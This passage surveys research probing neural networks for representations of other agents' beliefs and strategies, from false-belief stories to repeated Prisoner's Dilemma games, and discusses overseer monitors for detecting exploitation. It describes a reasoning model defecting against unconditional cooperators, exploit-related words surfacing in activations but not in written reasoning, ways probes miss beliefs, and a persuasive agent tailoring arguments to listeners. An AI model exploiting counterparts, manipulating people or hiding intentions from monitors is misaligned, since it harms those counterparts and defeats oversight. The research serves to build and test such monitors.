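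Kamel and colleagues trained a network based on the language model GPT-2 on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. They first probed it for hand rank, which is the combination a player's cards make with the shared cards, such as a pair or two pairs. A linear probe identified the rank with about 80% accuracy, and a small neural network probe reached about 98%. This result shows that the network had organised information about the cards, but it involves no uncertainty about another player, because hand rank follows directly from the cards.

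The second was a player's chance of winning. The team hid everyone's private cards except the first player's and trained a small neural network as a probe to predict that player's chance of winning, as estimated by simulation. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with those estimates. If the relationship is roughly linear, the probe accounts for about 35% of the variation.

Winning chances are closer to a belief about opponents, since they depend on what the others may hold, but they also depend heavily on the player's own cards. A pair of aces has a good chance of beating random hands, so a network could score well without learning anything from the opponents' bets. The probe worked best in the earliest layers, as one would expect if it relied mostly on the visible cards. Kamel and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network and no intervention, so it's unclear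 how much the network learned and whether it uses what it learned.

The researchers also removed single actions from the records, such as a fold or a raise, and trained probes to identify them, which they did correctly about 80% of the time. This is the closest the study comes to decoding what a player will do, but it isn't a clean test of intention, because the network was trained to fill gaps in records whose later items it could see and may have inferred a missing action from what followed. One of the actions was revealing one's cards at the end of a hand, which is particularly easy to recognise from the cards that come after it.

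None of these probes decoded an opponent's intention, such as a plan to bluff. The simulated players differed in their tendency to bluff, but the program drew new playing styles for every hand, so the network had only one hand in which to learn how someone played.

The same simulator could support a better experiment. The experimenter could run the simulated players many times, collect the deals in which they bet the same way, and count how often the opponent held each kind of hand. These proportions would be a better label than the opponent's actual cards, which even a perfect observer would often guess wrong. A probe that recovered the proportions while the first player's cards and the shared cards stayed the same would have found a belief about the opponent.

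### Teammates and opponents in Capture the Flag

Researchers probed networks for information about other players well before most of this work. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in teams of two, using only the pixels on the screen and the game's points. *Science* published the work in 2019. The team wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and applied them to the distant and recent past, the present and the future, which gave 200 labels for linear probes. Some concerned teammates and opponents, such as whether the agent had seen its teammate recently, whether the teammate was holding the opponents' flag and whether an opponent was holding the agent's own. The last two each had a single neuron whose activity indicated the answer,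 and the one for the teammate emerged after about 200,000 training games. The agents learned immediately useful facts about flags before facts about their teammate's situation. These questions are about what other players have done or are doing. One example the team gives of a question about the future, whether the agent will soon be in the opponents' base, is about the agent itself. The probes showed that agents trained by reward keep track of other players, but left open whether they represent what those players intend.

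## Language models and the beliefs of characters in stories

A network that represents what another agent believes must keep that belief separate from the facts. The two differ only when the agent is wrong, so psychologists use the false-belief task, in which a character misses an important event.

Suppose Marta leaves her umbrella in the hall cupboard and goes upstairs. While she is there, her son moves it to the car. Where will Marta look first? The right answer is the cupboard. In a matching true-belief version, Marta watches her son move the umbrella, and the right answer is the car. Anyone who just reports where the umbrella is will get only the true-belief version right, so a fair test needs both.

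Language models can take this test as plain text, and many pass. GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple version in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). But a model could get the right answer from patterns common in this type of story, so researchers have also looked for a representation of the character's belief in the model's activations.

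### Probing for the truth and for a character's belief

In an early study, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) probed Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The team added a statement to the story, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and recorded the model's activations at the statement's last token (a word or piece of a word).

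Each statement had two labels, one for whether it was true and one for whether Noor believed it. The labels agree when Noor sees the swap and differ when she doesn't. The team trained a separate linear probe for each label on each attention head, a part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true, and the best was right 97.8% of the time. Most heads gave no information about the character's belief, but a probe on the best one predicted it with 78.3% accuracy, averaged over 100 splits of the data. A probe that read only whether the statement was true would have predicted the belief perfectly in true-belief stories and always wrongly in false-belief ones. The probe on this head scored 80.7% and 76.2%, so the head must have contained other information. The words "does not see" aren't enough to predict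 the belief either, because the right label also depends on which milk the statement names. The network had therefore at least partly combined what the character sees with what the statement says.

To test whether the model used this information, Zhu and colleagues trained a joint probe with four classes, one for each combination of labels. They then pushed the activations of 16 heads along their probes' directions while the model answered questions about the stories. The table shows how often Mistral answered correctly.

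| Direction of the change | True-belief version | False-belief version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Toward "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Toward "the character believes this and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Without intervention, Mistral mostly answered as if characters believed whatever was true. Steering the model along the belief probe's direction did not correct this, even though the probe could read the characters' beliefs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the much stronger signal for the truth overwhelmed the signal for belief. Steering along the joint direction worked best, and random directions had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the model's answers depend on its activations along the joint direction.

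The last column is the most informative, because an edit that merely made the outdated answer more likely would also raise the false-belief score. When a model gets exactly one version of a story right, it has normally given the same answer to both, whether or not the character saw the change. Mistral got exactly one version right in 66% of stories before the edit and 35% after it. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of edit raised the false-belief score from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The share with exactly one right rose from 46% to 61%. The DeepSeek edit therefore seems mostly to have made the outdated answer more likely, and the evidence that such an edit strengthened a representation of the character's belief comes from Mistral.

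The directions also had some effect on predictions of what a character would do next. With directions taken from the belief questions, Mistral predicted the action correctly in both versions of 33% of stories, up from 26%. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended this kind of probing to models that process video and found attention heads that separated a character's view from an all-knowing view.

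### How a model looks up what a character knows

A probe can show that a head holds information about a belief, but not how the network computed that information. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the computation through Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person has no way of knowing. It was right about 95% of the time when the story did not mention who could see whom, and 92% when it did.

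The mechanism resembles a cloakroom. The attendant pins half of a numbered ticket to a coat and gives the visitor the other half, so nobody has to carry the coat around until its owner wants it. In the network, one copy of a label stays beside a piece of information, and another copy travels to the place where the model will need it. Attention then matches the two. Each token has a query vector q and a key vector k, and the weight that a later token gives to an earlier one is proportional to

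exp(q·k / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. When the two copies match, q·k is large, and the later token retrieves what is stored at the earlier one. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

While processing the story, the model labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second. The model copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", which also carries its own label, and does the same for Carla, the cup and "coffee". This binds each character to an object and its state.

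When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the final token. In the binding lookback, attention finds the drink associated with those two labels and retrieves the drink's own label, "second drink". In the answer lookback, the model uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

| Layers | Tokens | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and objects | Their own labels |
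| 33–38 | Drinks | Labels of the matching character and object, and of the drink |
| 34–52 | Final token | Label of the correct drink |
| After 56 | Final token | The drink itself |

Prakash and colleagues tested this with activation patching, the method that Jenner and colleagues used on the chess network, using 80 pairs of stories in each experiment. For the answer lookback, the second story put Carla first and gave her tea. When they copied the final token's activations from the second story into the first after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so the final token already encoded the drink. When they copied the activations between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer".

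Beer is the wrong answer to both stories, but the mechanism predicts it because the correct drink comes first in the second story and beer comes first in the original. A general disturbance would be unlikely to make the model choose beer so consistently, so this is the most convincing result in the study.

To test the binding, the team swapped the order of the two sentences without changing the words. They then replaced the activations at each drink in the original story with those at the same word in the reordered story. The model chose the other drink, most reliably when they did this in layers 33 to 38. Changing the labels at the characters and objects had little effect by itself, because the change reached both copies of each label and they still matched. When the team held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only one copy changed, the model again chose the other drink.

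### When one character sees another act

If the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model should be able to say what Bob believes about the cup. Prakash and colleagues took stories where the right answer was "unknown" and copied in activations from versions where the character could see the other's actions. Replacing the activations of the visibility sentence changed the answer when done between layers 10 and 23, and replacing those of the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. From layer 24 to 31, neither worked alone, but replacing both did. That fits a third lookback, because the two halves of the ticket are in different places by then, and changing only one leaves them mismatched.

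The team is less sure what this visibility lookback retrieves. They suspect it is the label of the character who was seen, which would let the model look up what that character did. The experiments could not settle this because each story had only two characters.

Steele and colleagues found independent evidence that models use information about who saw what. In their stories, two people paint the same cup in different colours, and an observer sees only one of them do it. In 99% of cases, switching which painter the observer saw changed the belief that Qwen2.5-7B attributed to the observer.

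The lookback study has limits as an account of belief. Its instructions included the rule that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action, so the model didn't have to supply it. Bob and Carla also handle different containers, so a character who misses an action lacks a belief instead of holding a false one. The binding and answer lookbacks would work just as well for "What did Carla put in the cup?", and only the visibility lookback is specific to what someone knows. However, Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in BigToM, which includes the story about Noor and has characters who do hold false beliefs.

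### Choosing between the belief and the facts

Steele and colleagues examined where a model separates a belief from the truth, using pairs of sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched the activations for a small set of directions such that copying in their values from another example would change the model's answer to a given colour.

The directions that controlled the answer about Anna's belief also controlled the answer about reality, with 87 to 95% of their usual effect in three families of models. They therefore store a colour without marking whether it is the real one or the one Anna believes. A separate set of directions, at the end of the question, selects between the belief and the facts. When the team copied these from a sentence about someone's belief about another object, a model that would have given the cup's real colour always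 gave the colour Anna believed, not the colour in the other sentence. Removing the belief-selecting directions from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on beliefs from 95.6% to zero.

In the study, a linear probe on the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct distinguished believed colours from real ones perfectly, unsurprisingly, since "believes" or "in reality" came just before them. But the directions at those words that controlled the model's answer did not distinguish believed colours from real ones. An overseer who relied on the probe would be looking in the wrong place for the step that determines whose view the model reports.

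Both mechanisms also suggest that a model infers a character's belief when it is needed. Before the question, the network may represent only who did what and who saw it. If a probe finds no belief at that stage, the model may still infer it a few words later.

### Wording that should not matter

A probe for others' beliefs would also have to work on text that its designers did not write. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) probed 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models, using the same kind of stories and labels as Zhu and colleagues. They criticised the earlier study for not controlling for possible confounds and added Hewitt and Liang's random-label check, in which probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance.

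Probes could read the truth with 95% accuracy even from the smallest model, and accuracy quickly approached 100% in larger ones. They were less accurate on characters' beliefs, reaching about 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B. Further training to follow instructions and hold conversations raised accuracy on beliefs by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B, but made little difference in the 70B model.

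The team then changed the prompts in four ways. They inserted ten random tokens before the statement, added an irrelevant statement from another story, specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, or told the model what the character had believed at first. The first two changes should not affect the answer, but the first three generally made characters' beliefs harder to read in the Llama-2 models, and the irrelevant statement did so in all of them. The paper plots these drops by layer and gives no single figure for them. Accuracy at reading the truth stayed high, falling only to about 95% with the irrelevant statement.

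This contrast rules out the explanation that the extra statement turned the last token's activations into a record of the wrong story, because the truth of the original statement should then have become hard to read as well. The representation of the character's view seems more fragile. An overseer's probe that performs well on tidy test stories may therefore miss the same belief in a cluttered conversation, even if another probe on the same activations still reads the facts correctly.

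Bortoletto and colleagues improved the models' answers by adding to their activations the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect completions. In Llama-2-13B-chat, this raised the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly from 47% to 91%. They interpret the added vector as taking another agent's perspective. But adding it also helped in stories where nothing relevant changed and no one had a false belief, so the vector may partly just make correct answers to this kind of question more likely.

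### Crediting a partner with one's own preferences

The unedited Mistral model tended to answer as if characters knew what was in the text it was given. People make a similar mistake about preferences, which psychologists call projection. For example, someone who loves the mountains may assume that a friend would also rather go there. Projection complicates tests of whether one agent models another, because an agent that projects will appear to model its partner whenever the two want the same things.

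Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested for projection in negotiations over job offers and supplier contracts. Two language models bargained over five issues. Each had a private table showing how many points each issue was worth to it, so the researchers knew both sides' true priorities. After 160 negotiations, the researchers froze the transcripts and asked a model to identify one side's most important issue.

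In the main comparison, this model read the transcript as an outsider with its own points table. The experimenters changed only that table, so that its priorities either matched or opposed the partner's. The partner's words and offers were identical in both conditions, so a reader relying only on them should have given the same answer in both. Other tests changed the partner's tone or described the partner as senior or junior.

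| What the experimenters set | Correct top priority |
|---|---|
| Reader's priorities match the partner's | 66.6% |
| Reader's priorities oppose the partner's | 51.6% |
| Partner sounds assertive | 52.5% |
| Partner sounds accommodating | 47.2% |
| Partner described as senior | 52.8% |
| Partner described as junior | 52.8% |

The reader's own table shifted accuracy by 15 percentage points, almost three times as much as the partner's tone did. As an outsider, the reader was right 53.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so it did learn something from the transcript. When the priorities matched, most of the extra accuracy probably came from the reader reporting its own.

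Li and colleagues also asked what the partner believed about the reader's priorities. The answers matched the partner's reported beliefs 72.5% of the time, although those beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time. The team concludes that the agents follow the conversation better than they infer the mental states behind it. That may be right, but one model answered all the questions for both sides, so it was predicting what the same model would conclude from the same transcript. Some of the 72.5% may reflect the model's agreement with itself.

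The study uses models' answers and not their activations, so it can't show whether a network contains a better estimate of the partner's priorities than its answers give. The same design would work with a probe, though. An experimenter could keep the transcript fixed and change only the agent's own table. If the probe's prediction of the partner's priority changes, the probe is at least partly reading the agent's own preferences.

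### From characters to live counterparts

The story experiments show that language models can represent someone as mistaken and use this in their answers, so an overseer shouldn't assume that an agent can't represent a counterpart's false belief. The joint probe has a class for false statements that a character believes, which is close to what an overseer would want to detect in an agent that might exploit a mistake. But an agent about to correct the mistake would presumably represent it too, so detecting that representation would not show what the agent intended to do.

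In a story, however, the narrator usually reports who saw what. A sales agent has to infer from the buyer's questions and offers that the buyer overlooked a clause, and the buyer may be hiding something. Success with stories doesn't show that a model can do this, and the negotiations suggest that the models there did it poorly. On one issue, both sides always wanted the same outcome, yet 76.6% of their deals missed it, about the same share as if the deals had been drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides.

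A story test also includes a direct question about the character's belief, whereas a live agent usually just has to choose its next message. The agent may never work out what its counterpart believes, even if it has all the information it needs to do so. A probe trained at the end of a statement about a belief may also fail when applied at the point where an agent decides what to write.

An experimenter could help test whether a probe trained on stories also works for live agents by controlling what each agent learns. Suppose a supplier agent knows that a delivery date has changed, and a buyer agent receives a separate message about the change in only half the trials. The supplier agent can't see whether the message arrived, but it can see the buyer agent's replies. If the probe could use the supplier agent's activations to distinguish the two cases, and an input baseline could not, the representation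 would have carried over from characters to a live counterpart. Adding the direction for "the buyer knows" to those activations should then make the supplier agent less likely to explain the change. A counterpart's strategy would be harder to test this way because it may become apparent only over many moves, as in repeated games.

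## Language models and their opponents' strategies in repeated games

An opponent in a repeated game reveals its strategy only through its moves, whereas the narrator of a story can state what a character believes. Researchers often study this setting with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets nothing.

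In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does, yet both players do better if both cooperate. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile because each player can respond to what the other did before. Suppose there is always a 70% chance of another round, and the opponent plays Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who always cooperates can expect

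3 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.7² × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.7) = 10 points

Against an opponent that retaliates, a player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point per round after that, or about 7.3 points in total. An opponent that cooperates unconditionally can be exploited because it never retaliates. A player who always defects against it can expect 5 / (1 − 0.7), or about 16.7 points, while the opponent gets nothing.

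Testing whether an opponent cooperates unconditionally carries a risk. Tit for Tat, an unconditional cooperator and a "grim" player, who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, all behave identically until someone defects. A test defection would expose the unconditional cooperator but would end cooperation with the grim player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that Tit for Tat never makes this test and so cannot exploit unconditional cooperators.

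Language models differ in how they respond to opponents in repeated games. In the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's models kept cooperating even as games became likely to end sooner, and their rivals exploited them heavily. Google's Gemini models adapted their play. The study examined only moves and written explanations, so it doesn't show what the models' activations encode about their opponents.

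### Five opponents and ten visible rounds

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) followed a model's view of its opponent sentence by sentence. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which writes out its reasoning before it acts, play 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed opponents. The prompt gave the payoffs, the 70% chance of another round and the moves from the last ten rounds, but did not name the game or list the possible opponents.

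After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the team cut the reasoning short, asked a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. They asked which of the five types the opponent was and, separately, whether the model would cooperate or defect. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, which are classifiers trained on activations, this method needs no training, so it can't succeed by memorising labels. However, the question may lead the model to compute something it otherwise wouldn't have, as in the story tests.

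| Opponent | Type identified: before reasoning | Type identified: after reasoning | Probability of best move: before | Probability of best move: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit for Tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Random guessing among five types would be right 20% of the time. Reasoning made the model much better at identifying unconditional cooperators, but hardly helped it identify Tit for Tat.

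The last two columns are easier to interpret as probabilities of defecting. Defecting is the best response to the first three opponents, but cooperating is the best response to Tit for Tat. As the model reasoned, its probability of defecting rose from 27% to 83% against unconditional cooperators, but also from 29% to 65% against Tit for Tat. Much of the apparent improvement in its play was therefore a general shift toward defection, which is the best response to most of these opponents. The model played well against the random opponent even though it rarely identified that opponent as random.

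The ten-round window also limits what the accuracy figures can show. Suppose the model and its opponent have both defected for more than ten rounds. Tit for Tat, a grim player and an unconditional defector would all have produced the same visible history. If they were equally likely at the start, even a perfect observer would give each a probability of about one third. Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge that a low probability for the true type is therefore not always a mistake. A program that checked which of the five strategies fit the visible moves would be a useful input baseline, but the study doesn't report one.

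### From "always cooperates" to defection

In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. It earned 136 points and its opponent earned 21. Each would have earned 90 if the model had kept cooperating.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues examined a model's reasoning in round 14 of a repeated game. The model restated the prompt in its first ten sentences. Around the eleventh, it wrote that the opponent had cooperated in almost all rounds, and the probability it gave to "always cooperates" began to rise. This probability fluctuated as the model reread the history, then settled around sentence 34. Within five more sentences, the model's probability of defecting rose sharply and stayed high.

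The averages over all 50 games against this opponent show the same pattern across rounds.

| Rounds | Probability given to "always cooperates" | Probability of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 11–20 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 21–30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

These averages alone can't show that the belief caused the defection. Defecting also produces the evidence for the belief, because an opponent that keeps cooperating after a defection can't be Tit for Tat or a grim player. The model also came to defect more against the grim and random opponents.

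The order of events within each round is better evidence. Against unconditional cooperators, the model's answer about the opponent typically settled 40% of the way through its reasoning, while its choice of move settled only at 98%. For all five opponents, changes in the belief predicted later changes in the planned move better than the reverse. But the prompt instructed the model to think about the opponent's likely move and then about its own long-run interest. A model that followed this instruction would discuss the opponent first, whether or not its conclusion about the opponent determined its move.

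Tirapongprasert and colleagues also removed single sentences from the reasoning and measured how much the model's predictions of the later sentences changed. Removing the sentence about the opponent's consistent cooperation affected the sentences in which the belief settled. This shows that the written reasoning influences what follows, but they did not edit any activations. A direct test would change the representation of the opponent but not the text, then check whether the model still planned to defect. The team suggests a similar experiment for future work.

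The model also tended to abandon correct beliefs. In 94.6% of the rounds against Tit for Tat that ended with the wrong answer, the model had the right answer earlier in its reasoning. As mutual defections built up in the visible history, it increasingly misidentified Tit for Tat as an unconditional defector. It then kept defecting, which made the mistake harder to discover.

### Words that the model does not write

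For a second kind of reading, Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model is disposed to write later. For each layer, they estimated how a small change in the activations h would change the final layer's activations, averaged over many prompts and positions:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying the activations by J and applying the model's output layer gives a ranked list of words. In one round against Tit for Tat, "exploit" and related words appeared in this list 605 tokens before the model wrote any of them.

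Across all the games, the team divided each round's reasoning into 40 parts and counted the parts in which a word from this family ranked among the top 20. The share of such parts was 22.7% against unconditional cooperators, 25.4% against random players and 13.9% against unconditional defectors. In 73.9% of rounds, these words appeared in the lens but not in the written reasoning, so an overseer who read only the text would have missed them.

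However, the word "exploit" can refer to either player exploiting the other. In the round against Tit for Tat, the model went on to write that the opponent might be exploiting it. An alarm triggered by the word couldn't distinguish an agent that plans to take advantage of someone from one that is guarding against it. The rate of 13.9% against unconditional defectors is also high, given that a player can't exploit an opponent that always defects.

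### What four moves should tell an observer

A model's belief about its opponent is easier to judge when we know what the evidence supports. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) provides a simple case. Its prompt describes an opponent that is one of two types. The first type plays action A with probability 0.28, the second plays it with probability 0.63, and each otherwise plays B. The opponent ignores everything the model does.

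Each A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second type by 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25, and each B multiplies them by 0.37 / 0.72 ≈ 0.51. If the two types are equally likely at first and the opponent plays A three times and B once, the odds become

(0.63 / 0.28)³ × (0.37 / 0.72) ≈ 5.85 to 1

The probability of the second type is 5.85 / 6.85, or 85%. The order of the moves makes no difference.

Because the evidence is noisy, even an ideal observer will often be wrong about the opponent's type. For this pair, an observer who always named the more probable type would be right 77% of the time after four rounds and 92% after 15. A probe that scores 77% after four rounds may be reading a perfect record of the evidence, and one that scored much higher would have to be using something other than the opponent's moves.

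### From observations to beliefs

Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-action games, a 20-card version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one player who doesn't know a secret word. They trained linear probes to read hidden facts from the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move. They also asked the models about these facts directly.

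The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five hidden facts, including the opponent's strategy and its secret card. The exception was the secret word, for which the team compared the activations with the model's own representations of the candidate words instead of training a probe. Comparing probes with answers somewhat favours the probes, since they learned from up to 2,600 labelled examples and the models had none. Still, the results suggest that an overseer who only asks a model about its opponent may underestimate what the model's activations contain.

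In the repeated games, the experimenters drew the payoffs at random for each trial, which helps separate the model's belief about its opponent from its own plan. The same belief made A the better move in some games and B in others, so a probe that read only the model's planned move would have predicted the opponent's strategy poorly. In Llama and Qwen, the correlation between the probe's estimate of the chance that the opponent would play A and the model's own probability of playing A was below 0.15.

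The team also trained an input baseline for Llama on the payoffs, past moves and descriptions of the types. It did nearly as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves, but it stayed near chance at identifying the opponent's type. In the formula for the odds, each move's weight depends on the probabilities in the prompt, which vary between trials, so a weighted sum of the raw inputs can't combine them correctly. The network must have done at least part of that computation.

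Probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time when the two opponent types differed only in their overall strategy. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had one strategy for "red" rounds and another for "blue" ones. It fell further or levelled off, in some cases near chance, when the model had to derive the strategies from two payoff tables. A nonlinear probe declined in the same way, so the linear probe's restriction to a weighted sum doesn't explain the drop. Some of the drop may be unavoidable, because an ideal observer's accuracy could also differ between the three tasks.

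The team therefore measured how beliefs changed from round to round. In the example, suppose the three A's come first. They bring the odds to 11.4 to 1, or 92%, and the B should then bring them down to 5.85 to 1. Expressed as logarithms, the correct change is

log(0.37 / 0.72) ≈ −0.67

Sobotka and colleagues computed this correct change for every move and compared it with the change in the probe's log odds. In early rounds with Llama, the slope relating the two was about 1, so a B lowered the log odds by roughly the right amount. In later rounds, the slope fell below 1, so the encoded belief moved too little. With a slope of 0.5, the same B would lower the probability only from 92% to 89%. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and correct changes had also fallen to less than half its initial value.

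Some of this decline may come from the probe. By round 15, the moves of an opponent of the second type will typically have pushed the odds to about 50 to 1, and distinguishing 98% from 99.5% does little to reduce a probe's training loss. But the models' stated beliefs also became less consistent with Bayes' rule over time, so the probe probably doesn't fully explain it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, showed a slower decline.

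### From beliefs to actions

To test whether the models use these beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's direction for a different opponent strategy to the activations. In about 70% of trials in the repeated games, this moved the model's action probabilities closer to those it showed against an opponent that really played that strategy. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was only about 50%, which is the level expected by chance. They conclude that beliefs influence actions weakly, which is reasonable, though they compared the results with chance and not with the effect of adding random directions of the same size.

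They also calculated what each model would have earned if it had acted perfectly on the probed belief. If b is the probed distribution of the opponent's moves and u(a, a′) the model's payoff when it plays a and the opponent plays a′, the best response is the action a that maximises

Σ b(a′) × u(a, a′)

where the sum runs over the opponent's possible moves a′. This would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have captured 96.2% of the gain that was possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy. Llama's actual play closed only 34.4% of the gap between choosing at random and playing optimally.

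The models clearly played badly, but only partly because they failed to use their beliefs. When payoffs are drawn at random, half of all games give a player one action that is better whatever the opponent does. In the published sample prompt, for example, B has a higher payoff than A against either move, so a model can find the best response by comparing payoffs, without any belief about the opponent. The models also favoured the letter A. They often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B.

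Newer models do better. The team could test GPT-5.4 mini only by asking for its beliefs. Acting perfectly on those stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

In the task with two payoff tables, Llama chose the best response to the opponent's true type 94% of the time, even though probes read the type from its activations less accurately than in the easier tasks. The team suggests that the model may have responded directly to the past moves and payoffs without first identifying the type. This is the most awkward result for an overseer, because it means a model can respond well to an opponent even when a probe finds little trace of the opponent's type.

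### Reading the opponent and the planned move together

A monitor for exploitation could combine a probe for the opponent's type with a probe for the agent's own next move, both read just before the agent acts. Predicting a defection isn't enough to identify exploitation, because the model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied was most likely to defect against unconditional defectors, where defecting is self-protection. Detecting that the agent has identified an unconditional cooperator isn't enough either, because the agent may go on cooperating.

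| Opponent's type in the activations | Planned move | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | Possible exploitation |
| Always cooperates | Cooperate | Restraint, or no interest in the extra points |
| Always defects | Defect | Self-protection |
| Unclear | Defect | Caution, habit or a missed reading |

If agents usually work out an opponent's strategy well before they choose a move, as that model did in its reasoning, the overseer would also have some warning. It could watch an agent more closely once the agent has identified an opponent as easy to exploit, and raise an alarm only if the agent then plans to exploit it.

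A probe for the opponent's type should track what the agent represents, even when the agent is wrong. An agent that defects because it mistakes a Tit for Tat player for an unconditional cooperator is still trying to exploit its opponent. A probe trained on opponents' true types learns to predict those types rather than what the agent believes, so an experimenter should test it on misleading histories, such as one in which a random player happened to cooperate ten times in a row.

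Even if both readings are right, they don't show that the agent defects because the opponent is exploitable. It might defect against everyone. The monitor could check this by running a copy of the agent on a history that differs only in how the opponent responded to earlier defections, and comparing the plans:

targeting = P(defect | opponent never retaliates) − P(defect | opponent plays Tit for Tat)

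In the results of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, that model's average defection rates against these two opponents were 83% and 65%, a difference of 18 percentage points. Most of its defection therefore didn't depend on whether the opponent would retaliate. The difference is only a rough guide, because the histories weren't matched and the model often misidentified Tit for Tat.

A probe can easily read information about the opponent even when something else largely determines the model's move. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found a direction in Llama-3-8B's activations that strongly controls its choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When they fixed the activations' component along this direction at different values, the probability of cooperating ranged from 0 to 92.5%. A probe could also read perfectly whether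 the opponent had been cooperating or defecting, but this was trivial because the prompt listed the opponent's moves, and the opponent had made the same move every round. Disabling the five attention heads that focused most on those moves changed the probability of cooperating by only about 4 percentage points.

The direction also depended on the data. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos derived it again from new prompts, they got a different direction, and fixing it in the same way had almost no effect. The names of the actions also affected the models' choices. Three larger models always cooperated when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but only 36 to 52% of the time when they were called "Circle" and "Square". Tirapongprasert and colleagues used "Cooperate" and "Defect" throughout, so their results may partly reflect the associations of those words. A monitor built on such games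 would need testing in the language of real negotiations, where people don't usually label offers as defections.

### When taking advantage is wrong

Defecting against a cooperator in a game isn't misconduct by itself. Tirapongprasert and colleagues prompted the model to serve its own long-run interest, and its opponents were simple programs that lost only points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, and notes that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence.

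If a monitor detects that a chess model represents its opponent as weak and plans to attack, the model is simply playing well, because both players accept the rules. In other settings, whether the same findings indicate wrongdoing depends on facts outside the network, such as what the operator has authorised and what the other side is entitled to expect. These facts matter even more when the other side is a person, whom a model may represent in similar ways.

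The entry gives an example from John Locke, who thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually costs 100 just because the captain has no choice but to pay. The captain may still be better off buying the anchor, so a monitor that checks only for harm would miss this. It would also need to compare the price with what other customers pay. For a sales agent, the monitor could look for a representation that the buyer is desperate, a plan to raise the price, and a final price well above what the agent offers buyers who can walk away.

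## Persuading models and the people they address

A seller who notices that a customer worries about money can start with the cheapest product, or quote a professor if the customer seems to trust experts. Lasting traits such as personality or education help a persuader choose an argument, while the listener's current state, such as doubt or distress, helps it decide when to press on. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) applies this idea to a persuasive agent that, at each turn, infers the listener's belief, desire and intention from the dialogue and picks a strategy to suit them. The agent succeeds if the listener's desire then shifts toward the agent's target.

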